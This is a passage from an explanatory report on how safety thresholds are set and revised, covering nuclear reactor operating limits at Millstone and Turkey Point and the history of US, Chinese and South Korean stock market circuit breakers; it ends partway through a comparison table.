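The specifications have to follow from the plant's safety analysis. Engineers start with an accident that the plant must survive, such as the sudden break of a large pipe. They assume that some of the emergency equipment also fails, then calculate how hot the containment (the strong building around the reactor) gets and how much pressure builds up inside it. If the building can withstand that heat and pressure, the operator must then keep the plant within the conditions the calculation assumed.

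One input to the accident analysis for Millstone's Unit 2 was the temperature of Long Island Sound. After an accident, heat would pass from the containment into a closed loop of water and then into seawater, which carries away less heat when it is warmer. In the analysis, the containment stayed below its design limits of 54 psi and 289 °F even with seawater at 77 °F (25 °C) and the loss of two cooling fans and a spray pump. The specifications set the seawater limit two degrees lower, at 75 °F.

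Josephine Ambrosini, the NRC's senior resident inspector at Millstone, looked up these numbers after the 2012 shutdown. In an email titled *UHS basis info* (Ambrosini, 2012), she wrote that the limit appeared conservative, but that the owner would need to do engineering work before anyone changed it. For instance, a heat exchanger with some blocked tubes might be acceptable with water at 75 °F but not at 77 °F.

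### One broken generator

If a plant loses its connection to the grid, emergency diesel generators power the cooling pumps. A reactor typically has two, either of which can supply enough power after an accident. Suppose one fails its monthly test at 8 a.m. on a Monday. The NRC's standard specifications for Westinghouse reactors, which owners adapt for their own licences, lead to this timetable:

| Deadline | What the operator must have done |
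| --- | --- |
| Monday, 9 a.m. | Checked the power lines from the grid, a check it then repeats every 8 hours |
| Tuesday, 8 a.m. | Established that the other generator doesn't have the same fault, or tested it |
| Thursday, 8 a.m. | Repaired the broken generator |
| Thursday, 2 p.m. | If the generator is still broken, brought the reactor to hot standby, with the chain reaction stopped but the plant still hot |
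| Friday, 8 p.m. | Brought the reactor to cold shutdown, with its water too cool to boil |

The three days until Thursday morning are the completion time, the time allowed for a repair or another required step before the reactor must shut down. The check on Tuesday guards against faults that the two generators share, such as contaminated fuel. If neither generator works, the operator has only two hours to restore one.

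Whoever chose the three-day countdown had to predict that, if one generator was out of service, the grid connection and the other generator would be very unlikely to fail together within 72 hours. They didn't need to forecast when a generator would break.

### From fixed deadlines to calculated ones

A fixed completion time takes little account of what other equipment is out of service. Three days without a generator is riskier if a cooling pump is also out. Since the mid-1980s, the NRC has let owners support changes to their specifications with probabilistic risk assessment. Analysts list the chains of failures that could damage the reactor core, estimate how often each would occur, and add up the estimates to get the core-damage frequency.

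In 2006, the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, published a way to calculate completion times from this figure, and the NRC accepted it in 2007. The method allows each fault to add at most 1 in 100,000 to the probability of core damage:

time allowed, in years = 0.00001 ÷ increase in core-damage frequency per year

A fault that adds 0.001 a year uses up the allowance in 0.01 years, or 3.65 days. A fault that adds 0.0001 a year would take 36.5 days, but NRC's *Final Revised Model Safety Evaluation* confirms that no calculated time may exceed 30 days. The cap limits the harm if the risk model is badly wrong. A similar calculation, with an allowance ten times smaller, covers accidents that would release a lot of radioactivity early. The operator must use the shorter of the two times.

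The programme can lengthen a deadline but never shorten one, because the operator can always fall back on the fixed time. In the NRC's worked example, a plant has 7 days to repair a piece of equipment and may then continue for as long as the calculation permits. If the calculation gives only 3.65 days, the plant still has 7. With the diesel generator, 3.65 days would extend the deadline from Thursday morning to just before midnight.

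Once an operator is past the fixed time, a second fault can sharply cut the time remaining. Suppose a plant has run for 20 days with a fault that adds 0.0001 a year. It has used about 55 percent of the allowance and has 10 days left under the cap. If another component then fails and the two faults together add 0.002 a year, the rest of the allowance will last about 20 hours. The operator has at most 12 hours to redo the calculation after an unexpected change like this.

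The allowance applies to each use, so a plant that used all of it ten times in a year would add 1 in 10,000 to its risk. Under the method, operators must therefore review the accumulated total periodically. In November 2016, the NRC suspended approval of the model specification because its staff had found problems while reviewing individual plants' requests. It approved a revised version two years later.

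Under the calculated deadlines, the NRC approves the method and the operator does the calculation. The operator has since gained some say over the method too. The NRC's approval of a September 2023 revision, reproduced in *Correction of TSTF-591, Revision 0* (Richards, Lashley and colleagues, 2024), requires a plant to report a newly developed method of calculating risk before first using it. The NRC doesn't have to act on the report if the method has already passed a type of expert review that the agency endorses, according to its *Draft Model Safety Evaluation* for the same change.

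Calculated completion times depend on a risk model that matches the plant. The NRC allowed the Limerick plant in Pennsylvania to use them in 2020. Its owner, Constellation, then decided to install a single digital system in place of the analogue electronics that detect trouble and shut the reactors down, and the NRC approved the change on 2 January 2026. Constellation had gone back to fixed completion times for some of the affected instruments until it could update the design and the risk model. In its *License Amendment Request to Reinstate and Apply RICT Applications* (2026), submitted in July, Constellation asked to restore the calculated times. The request excludes four functions missing from the risk model and any fault that leaves a function unable to trip (trigger its protective action).

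Going back to the fixed deadlines was sensible, because a calculated deadline is only as reliable as the model behind it. The fixed deadlines gave Constellation something to use while the model was out of date.

### Millstone, August 2012

By the summer of 2012, Dominion, Millstone's owner, knew the Sound might become too warm. Unit 2 could run on water between 75 and 77 °F as long as the average over the previous 24 hours stayed at or below 75 °F. Dominion first asked to measure the temperature differently rather than to raise the limit.

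The plant had been using the highest valid reading from its thermometers. Dominion wanted to average several readings whenever the water was well mixed. If three thermometers read 74.5, 74.8 and 75.1 °F, the highest is over the limit but the average, 74.8, is not. *Millstone Power Station Unit 2* (Kim, 2012) gives the NRC's reasons for agreeing. The pumps were the same size and drew from the same intake, so the water in the pipes should have been at nearly the same temperature, and averaging several instruments was accepted practice. When the water was poorly mixed, the plant would still have to use the highest reading.

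This is good engineering, but an earlier owner of the plant, Northeast Nuclear Energy Company, had asked for the opposite. Its *Proposed Revision to Technical Specifications* (1997) sought to remove the use of an average from the same limit, and the NRC amended the licence the next year. Over fifteen years the limit stayed at 75 °F, while the temperature compared with it changed from an average to the highest reading and back to an average.

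Dominion told the NRC that the water would probably pass the limit at about 5 p.m. on 10 August. The NRC approved the new method that day as an emergency amendment, which requires no advance notice to the public. The prediction was about a day early. Ambrosini (2012), in *Millstone Unit 2 UHS*, recorded what came next:

- At 9.30 p.m. on 11 August, the temperature passed 74.9 °F, which was the limit less an allowance for measurement error. The operators had six hours to reach hot standby.
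- At 12.44 a.m. they began to shut down.
- At 2.55 a.m., with the water cool enough again, they stopped and held the reactor at about 65 percent power.
- At 8.30 a.m. the 24-hour average reached 74.94 °F and a new six-hour countdown began. This time, the managers decided to carry on to hot standby even if the water cooled, to spare the staff another reversal.
- At 1.46 p.m. the reactor reached hot standby, 44 minutes before the deadline.

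A day or two later, the water briefly reached 77 °F, the temperature assumed in the accident analysis, according to CT Mirror, a Connecticut news site. Unit 2 was already off by then, so the trigger worked as intended.

The specifications did not say how far below the limit the water should be before a restart. *Millstone UHS Current Status* (Kim 2012) lists the options under discussion on 16 August. The cautious one was to wait until at least 10 September, and the other was to restart once the 24-hour average had been at or below 73 °F for three days in a row and a ten-day projection showed no significant warming. Like Germany's emergency brake, the second option would have made restarting harder than stopping. It would also have relied on a weather forecast, unlike the limit itself. The reactor began powering up on 24 August and reached full power the next day, with the water at about 72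 °F.

In May 2013, Dominion asked the NRC to raise the limit to 80 °F for both of Millstone's working reactors. A spokesman said the Sound had been warming for 40 years and the company expected the conditions of 2012 to recur. The NRC agreed for Unit 2 in April 2014 and for Unit 3 that July. In The Day's *Millstone 2 may now use warmer cooling water*, the company says its only equipment change was a set of more sensitive thermometers. An NRC spokesman told the newspaper that the agency had checked, among other things, that the diesel generators could still shed their heat up to 30 days after a severe accident.

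### Turkey Point, July 2014

The two reactors at Turkey Point, near Miami, are cooled by 168 miles of shallow canals. Water takes about 44 hours to circulate through them and release its heat to the air. The limit on the water's temperature was 100 °F (38 °C). In early July 2014, the canals came close to that limit, and the owner, Florida Power & Light, asked the NRC to raise it to 104 °F. The company blamed unusually dry weather and algae, which made the water worse at shedding heat.

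The canals passed 100 °F at 2.54 p.m. on Sunday 20 July, while the NRC was still reviewing the request. At 6 p.m., about three hours into the countdown, the NRC told the company by telephone that it would not enforce the limit for the time being. Sortir du nucléaire (2014), a French campaign group, reproduces the official event notice.

This is called a notice of enforcement discretion. The limit stays in the licence, but the regulator promises not to act on a breach for a stated period. NRC's *Extension of Notice of Enforcement Discretion* (2014) explains that demand for power was high and that losing both reactors could have destabilised the voltage in southern Florida. The NRC weighed the danger to the public from a failing grid against the danger from running the reactors with warmer water. It described this judgement as qualitative, although it also checked the company's estimates of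 the added risk.

The NRC set conditions of its own. If the water passed 103 °F, the company would have to follow the normal shutdown deadlines. The discretion would end on 9 August or earlier if:

- the peak temperature had been below 96 °F for three days in a row and was falling;
- the NRC had decided on the request for a higher limit;
- the grid could do without the two reactors, meaning that losing them would not cause the highest level of power emergency.

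The NRC suspended the 100 °F limit by writing several other thresholds. It did so because of what a shutdown might do to other people's electricity supply. The analysis behind the limit was about accidents inside the plant and did not consider that effect.

On 8 August, the day before the discretion would have run out, the NRC raised the limit from 100 °F to 104 °F. At Millstone, the accident analysis had assumed warmer water than the limit allowed. NRC's *Turkey Point Nuclear Generating Unit Nos. 3 and 4* (2014) shows that Turkey Point's analysis assumed only 100 °F, the same as the old limit, so the company had to find its margin elsewhere.

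The company found the margin in the heat exchangers, bundles of thin metal tubes through which the plant's closed loop of water gives up heat to canal water. In the worst accident, the water leaving the exchangers for the plant would peak at 158.6 °F. That is 58.6 degrees hotter than canal water at 100 °F. With the canals at 104 °F, the difference falls about 7 percent, to 54.6 degrees, and heat flows more slowly. Cleaner tubes can make up for this. The original analysis allowed for a good deal of dirt and scale on the tubes, with a resistance to heat flow of 0.0030 in engineers' units. The company reran the calculation with 0.002714, about 10 percent lower, and the peak came out at 158.5 °F, almost the same as before.

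The new licence therefore allowed warmer water but required cleaner tubes, so compliance depended less on the weather and more on maintenance, which the operator could control. The operator had to test the exchangers every 14 days instead of every 31, and to check the canals every hour when they were above 100 °F.

The review also raised a question about the old canal limit of 100 °F. The company's documents called for water no hotter than 150 °F to cool the seals on certain emergency pumps, but the analysis showed that even at the old limit, the cooling water would exceed that for several hours after an accident. The NRC staff rejected the company's first answer. The company then provided a manufacturer's test in which seals had survived 300 °F without cooling, and an analysis showing that the other pumps could tolerate 165 °F.

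### Excess margin or lost safety?

The NRC holds that neither change made the plants meaningfully less safe. Dave Lochbaum of the Union of Concerned Scientists, one of the industry's best-known critics, agreed about Turkey Point. His *Turkey Point Nuclear Plant in Hot Water* (2015) found that the extra four degrees had "little to no impact on safety margins" because the heat exchangers had spare capacity.

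He objected to the fast track. He thought the first owners to run into warm water could claim surprise, but Turkey Point's owner should have seen the problem coming, because the NRC had raised limits at Millstone and at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania within the previous two years. He thought the owner should have applied through the normal process, which gives the public longer to comment. The NRC had refused to treat the request as an emergency, because it had time to publish a notice first. But the dispute over the canals went to the NRC's Atomic Safety and Licensing Board, which hears challenges to licences, only after the higher limit was in force.

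The NRC's rules support part of his complaint. An owner that wants an emergency amendment must explain why it couldn't avoid the emergency, and the NRC is supposed to refuse if the owner caused the emergency by applying late. At Millstone, the NRC accepted that Dominion could not reasonably have applied sooner. Six days later, considering the next step of raising the limit itself, Ambrosini asked "Should they have done this long before now?" and answered "Probably".

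The argument that the limits have loosened is based on the direction of the changes. According to the NRC's 2011 guide, the risk-based improvements that plants proposed typically relaxed a completion time or made a test less frequent. An owner loses money when a limit restricts its plant, so it has a strong reason to look for excess margin, while nobody has an equally strong reason to look for limits that are too lax. The NRC can impose stricter limits, but it usually has to justify the cost.

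Small changes can also add up. To issue an amendment without waiting for a hearing, the NRC must find, among other things, that it causes no significant reduction in a margin of safety, and it applies this test to each request separately. At Turkey Point, it allowed a 4.5 percent increase in power in 1996 and a further 15 percent in 2012. Each increase sent more waste heat into the canals, and Lochbaum blames the increases and global warming for the high canal temperatures in 2014. The company's explanation of algae and dry weather may also be right, since these can more easily push the canals to 100 °F when they are already hotter.

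Judging by the containment figures, raising the temperature limit used up very little of the pressure margin. The highest accident pressure the company had calculated was 54.1 psi, 0.9 below the design limit of 55. Canal water at 104 °F added about 0.02 psi. Correcting an error that Westinghouse, the reactors' designer, had found in its own calculations added up to 0.13 psi, more than six times as much.

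On this evidence, the Turkey Point change mostly corrected excess margin, but the public got a worse process than it should have. The Millstone change is harder to judge. Its new limit of 80 °F was three degrees above what the original analysis assumed, so it went beyond the old two-degree margin and relied on new calculations. Neither plant has had the kind of accident that would test the calculations.

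### What the limits leave out

Each of these limits keeps an assumption in the plant's accident analysis true. If the analysis left out an event, a plant can meet all its specifications and still be in danger from that event.

On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9 earthquake struck off Japan. The three reactors running at the Fukushima Daiichi plant shut down automatically, as designed, and the diesel generators started when the grid failed. About 50 minutes later, a tsunami 14 to 15 metres high hit the plant, which was designed for about 6. Only one of the 13 diesel generators could still supply power, and the cores of three reactors melted over the following days. TEPCO, the plant's owner, had calculated in 2008 that a tsunami might reach 15.7 metres, but it doubted the result and had not raised its defences.

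The American limit on diesel generators gives an operator with two broken generators two hours to repair one before the reactor must shut down. A limit like that would not have helped at Fukushima, where the reactors had already shut down. A reactor keeps producing heat for days after the chain reaction stops, and the operators needed electricity to remove it. Fixed deadlines also assume that faults are few and mostly independent, but one wave disabled nearly everything at once. A calculated deadline would have had a similar weakness, because leaving a hazard out of a risk model amounts to setting its risk to zero.

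In 2012, the NRC ordered US nuclear plants to keep portable pumps and generators and to plan how to cool their reactors during a long loss of normal power. It made this a permanent rule in 2019. Operators prepare for a loss of power whatever its cause, so the rule does not depend on predicting the disaster.

The rules on which disasters a plant's design must cover are now open to revision. In May 2025, President Donald Trump ordered the NRC to carry out a "wholesale revision" of its regulations (Executive Order 14300). On 1 July 2026, the agency proposed what NRC (2026) called the most comprehensive modernisation of reactor licensing in decades. Power Magazine, a trade publication, counted 17 measures in the package, including changes to Part 50, which contains the rule on technical specifications. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (Hale, 2026) reports that they would apply to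 existing plants as well as new ones.

One measure in the NRC's published text would add definitions of "design basis event" and "beyond design basis event" to its general regulations. Design basis events are the ones a plant's safety analysis has to cover, and many operating limits follow from that analysis. A tsunami like Fukushima's would lead to stricter limits only if it counted as a design basis event.

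By late October 2026, the NRC had finalised one major change to its reactor rules under the order. *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (Hale, 2026) reports that companies may now support applications for commercial reactors with test data from the Energy and War Departments' demonstration programmes. That rule concerns how new designs get a licence. In July 2026, 10 CFR 50.36 still required an operator that did not meet a limiting condition to shut down or take the permitted remedial action.

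## How have stock market circuit breakers been set and reset?

A market-wide circuit breaker halts trading on all exchanges when a share index falls by a set percentage in a day. US exchanges adopted their first one in 1988, but set its threshold in points on the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies. Share prices more than tripled over the next nine years, so the same number of points became a much smaller percentage fall. The rule first halted trading in October 1997, when the markets were functioning well. The exchanges raised the thresholds the next year and lowered them again in 2012. The 2012 thresholds halted trading four times in March 2020.

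### Why plan a halt?

On 19 October 1987, the Dow fell 508 points, or 22.6 percent, compared with 12.8 percent on the worst day of the 1929 crash. President Reagan asked a committee under the banker Nicholas Brady to investigate. Its report (Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms, 1988) traced much of the damage to institutions that used "portfolio insurance", a strategy of limiting losses by selling more shares as prices fell. This can work for one investor, but many tried it at once and there weren't enough buyers. Three of these institutions alone sold almost $2 billion of shares that day.

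By the next day, order systems were overloaded and trading had stopped piecemeal in many shares, options and futures (contracts whose value follows a share index). Some clearinghouses, which settle trades between brokers, paid late. Rumours that large firms were about to fail made banks reluctant to lend until the Federal Reserve provided money and reassurance.

Brady's committee concluded that a market under enough selling pressure will shut down whether or not anyone has planned for it. It preferred halts designed in advance to "the unavoidable circuit breakers of chaos and system failure". A planned pause would give firms time to settle up and check that everyone was solvent, and would let exchanges publish the imbalance of orders, which might attract bargain hunters. Large investors would also know from a written limit not to count on selling huge amounts quickly. The committee accepted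 that a halt can trap people who want to sell, but said that a violent market does that anyway.

The argument for circuit breakers required an estimate of the level at which buyers were likely to run out, but not a forecast of when the next crash would come. US exchanges have set that level in four different ways.

### How 250 points shrank

A federal working group proposed the first numbers in May 1988. Trading would stop for one hour if the Dow fell 250 points below the previous day's close, and for two hours if it fell 400. The exchanges adopted them that October. With the Dow near 2,100, the thresholds worked out as:

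250 ÷ 2,100 ≈ 12 percent

400 ÷ 2,100 ≈ 19 percent

The working group knew that these percentages would change as the index moved. *Trading Analysis of October 27 and 28, 1997* (1998), a staff report from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, notes that the group expected quarterly reviews to keep the thresholds near 12 and 20 percent. But the exchanges left the point thresholds unchanged for more than eight years.

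| Date | Dow, roughly | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 1988 | 2,100 | 250 points, 12 percent | 400 points, 19 percent |
| July 1996 | 5,500 | 250 points, 4.5 percent | 400 points, 7 percent |
| Late 1996, when the exchanges proposed new numbers | 6,500 | 350 points, 5.4 percent | 550 points, 8.5 percent |
| 27 October 1997 | 7,715 | 350 points, 4.5 percent | 550 points, 7.1 percent |

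Regulators had noticed the problem by 1995. In July 1996, they approved shorter halts of 30 and 60 minutes and urged the exchanges to raise the thresholds. That autumn, the SEC said that only declines of "historic proportions" should stop trading. At the time, a fall of 4.1 percent was enough, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SEC Urges Markets to Ease Circuit Breakers*. The exchanges raised the thresholds to 350 and 550 points in early 1997, but the Dow kept rising. By that October, the lower threshold would have had to be about 926 points to match the original 12 percent.

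The threshold for closing every stock market in the country drifted to a fall of 4.5 percent without anyone deciding on that figure, because any change needed agreement among the stock and futures exchanges and approval from two regulators. There was probably little urgency either, since the rule had never halted trading and its drift had not yet harmed anyone. Two weeks before the first halt, Susan Phillips, a Federal Reserve governor, questioned the common view that circuit breakers were one of the successes of the reforms after the crash. She pointed out in *Circuit Breakers* (Phillips, 1997) that nobody had ever used one to stop trading, or had to restart trading afterwards.

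### The halts of 27 October 1997

Investors worried about financial turmoil in Asia sold American shares through the day. At 2.36 p.m. the Dow was down 350 points, and trading stopped for half an hour. It resumed at 3.06 p.m., and by 3.30 p.m. the Dow was down 550 points, which triggered a second halt. That halt was supposed to last an hour, but the market normally closed at 4 p.m., so trading was over for the day. The next morning the Dow fell another 2.6 percent before it rallied and finished 4.7 percent up.

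SEC staff interviewed traders at twelve of the most active brokers and three fund companies. All the firms said the first halt had come too early. The Dow had fallen that far on eleven earlier days since 1945, and the staff found little sign of the shortage of buyers that had forced markets to stop in 1987. Most firms waited out the half hour. The staff thought the early close was unnecessary too. It left one firm with a loss of more than $1 million on an options position it could not close, and many more could have suffered if a large batch of options had expired that day.

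The halt was a false alarm, caused by the threshold's drift from its original 12 percent. At 12 percent, the Dow would have had to fall 926 points to trigger a halt, and it fell 554.

In April 1998, the exchanges switched to thresholds of 10, 20 and 30 percent falls. They converted these into points at the start of each quarter, using the Dow's average close in the previous month, so the thresholds could drift from those percentages for only three months at a time. A fall of 10 percent before 2 p.m. would stop trading for an hour, and one between 2 and 2.30 p.m. would stop it for half an hour. After 2.30 p.m. it would not stop trading, because regulators and senators wanted the market to reach its normal close whenever possible. A fall of 20 percent after 2 p.m. would end trading for the day, and a fall of 30 percent would end it at any hour.

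### The flash crash of May 2010

Between 2.32 and 2.45 p.m. on 6 May 2010, the Dow dropped about 9 percent for no obvious reason, then rebounded within minutes. According to the exchanges' *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), about one share in seven fell further than the wider market, and some traded at a penny.

The Dow did not fall 10 percent during the flash crash, so there was no market-wide halt. A 10 percent fall would not have caused one either, because the crash happened after 2.30 p.m., when the 10 percent rule stopped applying. The exchanges had added that cut-off to avoid another early close like the one in 1997.

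The indicator was also poorly suited to this kind of event, because it measured how far the Dow had fallen since the previous day, while the danger of the flash crash was its speed. The Chicago futures exchange had an automatic rule that did respond to speed. At about 2.45 p.m., around the time the fall ended, this rule paused trading in the main share-index contract for five seconds after a rapid 5 percent drop.

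Connault (2020), writing for the stock exchange IEX, recalls a consensus that a market-wide halt would have been better. In 2012, the SEC approved lower thresholds for market-wide halts and a separate system that pauses trading in a single stock when its price moves too far within a few minutes.

### The present rule

The 2012 rule replaced the Dow with the S&P 500, an index of 500 large companies that covers much more of the market. The thresholds are now recalculated daily from the previous close. If the S&P 500 closes at 5,000, the next day's thresholds are 4,650, 4,350 and 4,000.

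| Level | Fall from previous close | Before 3.25 p.m. | From 3.25 p.m. |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 7 percent | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 2 | 13 percent | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 3 | 20 percent | Trading ends for the day | Trading ends for the day |

Levels 1 and 2 can each stop trading only once a day. All three levels are triggers. Computers check the index every second, and a breach sends a message that stops trading in more than 9,000 shares and funds. The rule would have left the market open on 27 October 1997, when the S&P 500 lost 6.9 percent.

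The MWCB Working Group describes the history as a pendulum swinging between wide and narrow thresholds. That fits the 1998 change, made in response to a halt that people thought was wrong, and the 2012 change, made in response to a crash that triggered no halt. It fits the first swing less well, because most of the narrowing from 12 to 4.5 percent happened while the rules stayed the same.

### Four halts in March 2020

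As Covid-19 spread, the S&P 500 crossed the 7 percent threshold on four days out of eight:

| Date | Time of halt | Lowest point of the day | Close |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9 March | 9.34 a.m. | −8.0 percent | −7.6 percent |
| 12 March | 9.35 a.m. | −9.6 percent | −9.5 percent |
| 16 March | 9.30 a.m. | −12.2 percent | −12.0 percent |
| 18 March | 12.56 p.m. | −9.8 percent | −5.2 percent |

On 16 March, trading halted one second after the market opened, and the index later fell to within a percentage point of the second threshold.

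The SEC asked the exchanges to study these halts. Their working group, which included advisers from firms such as BlackRock and Citadel Securities, compared the four days with January 2020, when markets were calm, and with the other trading days between 24 February and 1 May, when they were not. It looked mainly at four things:

- **Reopening:** every share in the S&P 500 was trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt.
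- **Volume:** on the three days with early halts, the auctions that opened and reopened trading together handled about as many shares as opening auctions had in January, so buyers and sellers had not disappeared.
- **Volatility:** quoted prices jumped around more than usual from one second to the next on the four days, but settled quickly after trading resumed.
- **Pauses in single shares:** in most cases, more of the shares that paused after the reopening did so because they were rising than because they were falling.

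The working group concluded that the halts appeared to have calmed the market without causing harm. The evidence that they did no harm is good, but the evidence that they calmed the market is weaker, because nobody knows what prices would have done without them. Three of the halts came within six minutes of the opening, and the exchanges note that the first 15 minutes are often the most volatile of the day, so some calm would probably have followed anyway. The group also concluded that volatility settled near January's levels, but its own analysis found this only for exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of assets. Other shares settled at the higher level typical of that spring.

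Still, many of the same kinds of firms had condemned the 1997 halts, so their approval in 2020 counts for something.

### What the exchanges left alone

The working group recommended keeping the percentage thresholds and the 15-minute halt. An advisory panel had suggested in 2016 raising the first threshold back to 10 percent. The exchanges replied that the S&P 500 had fallen 7 percent below its previous close, at any point in the day, only 16 times since 1962. They also rejected a cut to 5 percent, citing the low thresholds of 1997.

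The timing of the halts was more controversial. After 9 March, several people on an earlier task force of exchanges, regulators and trading firms doubted that trading should stop before every share had opened. The task force considered starting the rule at 9.45 a.m., using a higher threshold for the first 15 minutes, or skipping the first halt if futures prices had already shown a 7 percent fall before the opening. It rejected all three because by the third or fourth halt traders had learned how the existing rule worked, and a more complicated one could go wrong in new ways. Bad news might also break at 9.29 a.m., leaving nobody time to prepare.

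The group also kept the S&P 500 as the indicator, despite a delay that Connault measured on 9 March. Until a share has traded that day, the index uses its price from the previous close. If shares that make up 60 percent of the index have opened 8 percent down and the rest have not opened, the index shows a fall of only 4.8 percent. On 9 March, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 was 7 percent down in early trading at about 9.10 a.m. Three seconds after the opening, the index showed a fall of 5.6 percent, because 169 of its members listed on the New York Stock Exchange had not yet traded. The index took more than four minutes longer to show a 7 percent fall than an up-to-date measure would have.

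The exchanges could have avoided this delay by using the fund's price instead. They declined because one large burst of orders can distort a fund's price much more easily than an index of 500 separate prices. In December 2020, the price of the biggest S&P 500 fund jumped from about $365 to $378 and back in less than a second.

The changes that did follow were mostly to futures. Before March 2020, the Chicago exchange didn't let its S&P 500 contract fall more than 5 percent overnight, so traders could not tell from its price whether shares would open 6 percent down or 10. The exchange widened the limit to 7 percent and began reopening futures five minutes before shares, so that futures prices could guide the reopening of shares. The SEC made the 2012 rules for shares permanent in 2022. The S&P 500 fell about 6 percent on 4 April 2025, which was not enough to reach the first threshold.

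Research on other halts has reached similar findings to the exchanges' study. *Market impacts of circuit breakers* (Guillaumie, Loiacono and colleagues, 2020) studied halts among 10,000 shares and other instruments on EU markets between April and December 2016. Prices moved significantly less after a halt, but the gap between buying and selling prices widened, which makes trading more expensive. When the main exchange paused a share, trading in it also largely stopped on smaller exchanges that had stayed open, because investors waited for the main exchange to set a new price. These were mostly halts in single instruments, though, so the calm that followed them is weak evidence about how halts work in a market-wide panic.

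### Do traders rush for the exit?

Suppose the market is down 6 percent today, a 7 percent fall will stop trading, and a fund manager plans to sell some shares tomorrow. The manager may sell now to avoid being stuck, and if enough people do this, they push the fall to 7 percent. Economists call this the magnet effect. If it is strong, a circuit breaker helps cause the falls it was meant to interrupt.

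The SEC's staff examined the trading records of 27 October 1997 for signs that the circuit breakers' thresholds had pulled prices towards them. For the first halt, the evidence was mixed but mostly against this. The Dow came within seven points of the threshold at 1.59 p.m. and then recovered about 70 points, and trading volume did not surge before the halt. The evidence was stronger for the second halt. Shares in the S&P 500 fell by 0.01 percent a minute in the morning, 0.03 percent a minute before the first halt and 0.10 percent a minute between the two halts. Nearly all the firms said the second threshold had pulled prices towards it, because everyone knew that reaching it would end the day's trading. But the fall didn't speed up steadily as prices neared the threshold, and the staff were unwilling to draw a firm conclusion from one afternoon.

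China's experience in January 2016 is the best-known case for the magnet effect. Under a rule that took effect on 1 January, trading would stop for 15 minutes if the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, fell 5 percent, and for the rest of the day if it fell 7 percent. The index crossed both thresholds on 4 January, the first trading day, and again on 7 January, when the market closed within half an hour of opening. That evening the regulator suspended the rule, which had lasted four trading days.

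Guillaumie and colleagues suggest that investors who feared being locked in may have rushed to sell, but add that the market was already under stress. The yuan was weakening, and a ban on sales by large shareholders was about to expire. After the rule was dropped, the CSI 300 fell roughly another 10 percent by the end of January, so the circuit breaker can't have been the only cause. But its design made a rush more likely. The two thresholds were only two percentage points apart, and reaching the second closed the market for the day. That second threshold, 7 percent, was also low for China, where the index had fallen further on several days in the summer of 2015.

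The American exchanges found no magnet effect in March 2020. They pointed out that the S&P 500 fell 6.07 percent on 11 March without reaching the 7 percent threshold, and that on the four days with halts it kept falling after trading reopened and settled at levels unrelated to the 7 and 13 percent thresholds. The second point is less persuasive, because the magnet effect concerns the rush before a halt, not where prices end up. Three of the four days also tell us little, because prices had already fallen overnight. On 16 March, the index reached the threshold in one second, too quickly for traders to race it. The fairest test is 18 March, when the index slid for about two hours before the halt.

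More direct evidence comes from *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility*, by the World Federation of Exchanges, the exchanges' global trade body. Its researchers used detailed trading data on companies just inside and just outside the S&P 500. They found that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading right before the March 2020 halts, rather than rushing to trade. Selling pressure eased after trading resumed, and the results were much the same for both groups of companies. But the firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell were more reluctant to do so after a market-wide halt than after a halt in a single share.

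One plausible reading of the evidence, based on few cases, is that the danger of a magnet effect depends on what happens when the threshold is reached. A 15-minute halt delays sellers only briefly, so they have little reason to rush to sell before it. The strongest signs of a magnet effect come from October 1997 and January 2016, when the next threshold was close and reaching it would end trading for the day. It is still unclear how traders would behave as the S&P 500 neared a 20 percent fall, the only level that now closes the US market for the day, and the working group declined to guess.

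### South Korea, 2026

South Korea used its circuit breaker heavily in 2026. Xinhua's *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs* (2026) explains that trading stops for 20 minutes when the Kospi, the country's main share index, has been down 8 percent for more than a minute, and again when the fall reaches 15 percent. A 10-minute auction follows each of these halts. A fall of 20 percent ends trading for the day.

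On 28 July, the Kospi was down 8 percent by 10.16 a.m. as investors sold chip makers' shares. It kept falling after the halt and closed 10.84 percent down, according to Prokerala's *Seoul shares in free fall, bourse operator issues circuit breaker for Kospi* (2026). Trading stopped again the next day. On 15 October, the exchange halted its smaller market, the Kosdaq, which closed more than 7 percent down but had regained about 5 percent by the following afternoon, according to The Korea Times' *KRX issues buy-side sidecar amid KOSDAQ's sharp increase* (2026). The Korea Herald's *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026) reports that the exchange's tenth halt of the year came on 6 November, three minutes after the market opened. These episodes show that a halt does not reliably stop a fall, though Brady's committee never gave that as its purpose.

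The exchange also has a milder rule, the "sidecar", which stops only automated trading in bundles of shares, for five minutes. On the Kospi, it applies when index futures rise or fall by 5 percent for at least a minute. Im (2026), in *Do South Korea's sidecars still serve purpose?*, reports that the sidecar had been triggered 49 times in 2026 by late September, compared with 26 times in 2008, during the global financial crisis.

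The sidecar's threshold is a percentage, so rising prices don't make it stricter, as they did with the American point thresholds. But when prices start to swing more, a 5 percent move that was once a sign of trouble can become fairly ordinary and trigger the sidecar every week or so. The rule dates from 2001, before fast computerised trading became widespread. Market experts told Im that it was outdated and needed revision. They also noted that the threshold can't distinguish a real threat to the market from a brief imbalance caused by one large trade.

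## Did the thresholds depend on forecasts?

Most of the thresholds in these four fields required no forecast of timing. The people who wrote reactor limits and trading halts, for example, did not have to predict when a pump would fail or a market would crash. All of the thresholds did depend on other predictions, and the thresholds that went wrong mostly did so because conditions when they were reached were not what the people who set them had expected.

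A prediction can enter a state-contingent commitment in five places. The driver who will fit new tyres at 3 millimetres of tread chooses the indicator by assuming that tread depth will continue to reflect grip, and chooses the level by assuming something about braking at that depth. The condition itself can refer to the future, as it would if the driver promised to act once the garage expected the tread to reach 3 millimetres before winter. Because replacing the tyres takes time, the commitment also depends on how fast the old ones will wear meanwhile. Finally, the driver chooses the action by assuming that new tyres will make the car safer.

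| Where a prediction enters | Interest rates | Pandemic plans | Reactor limits | Trading halts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
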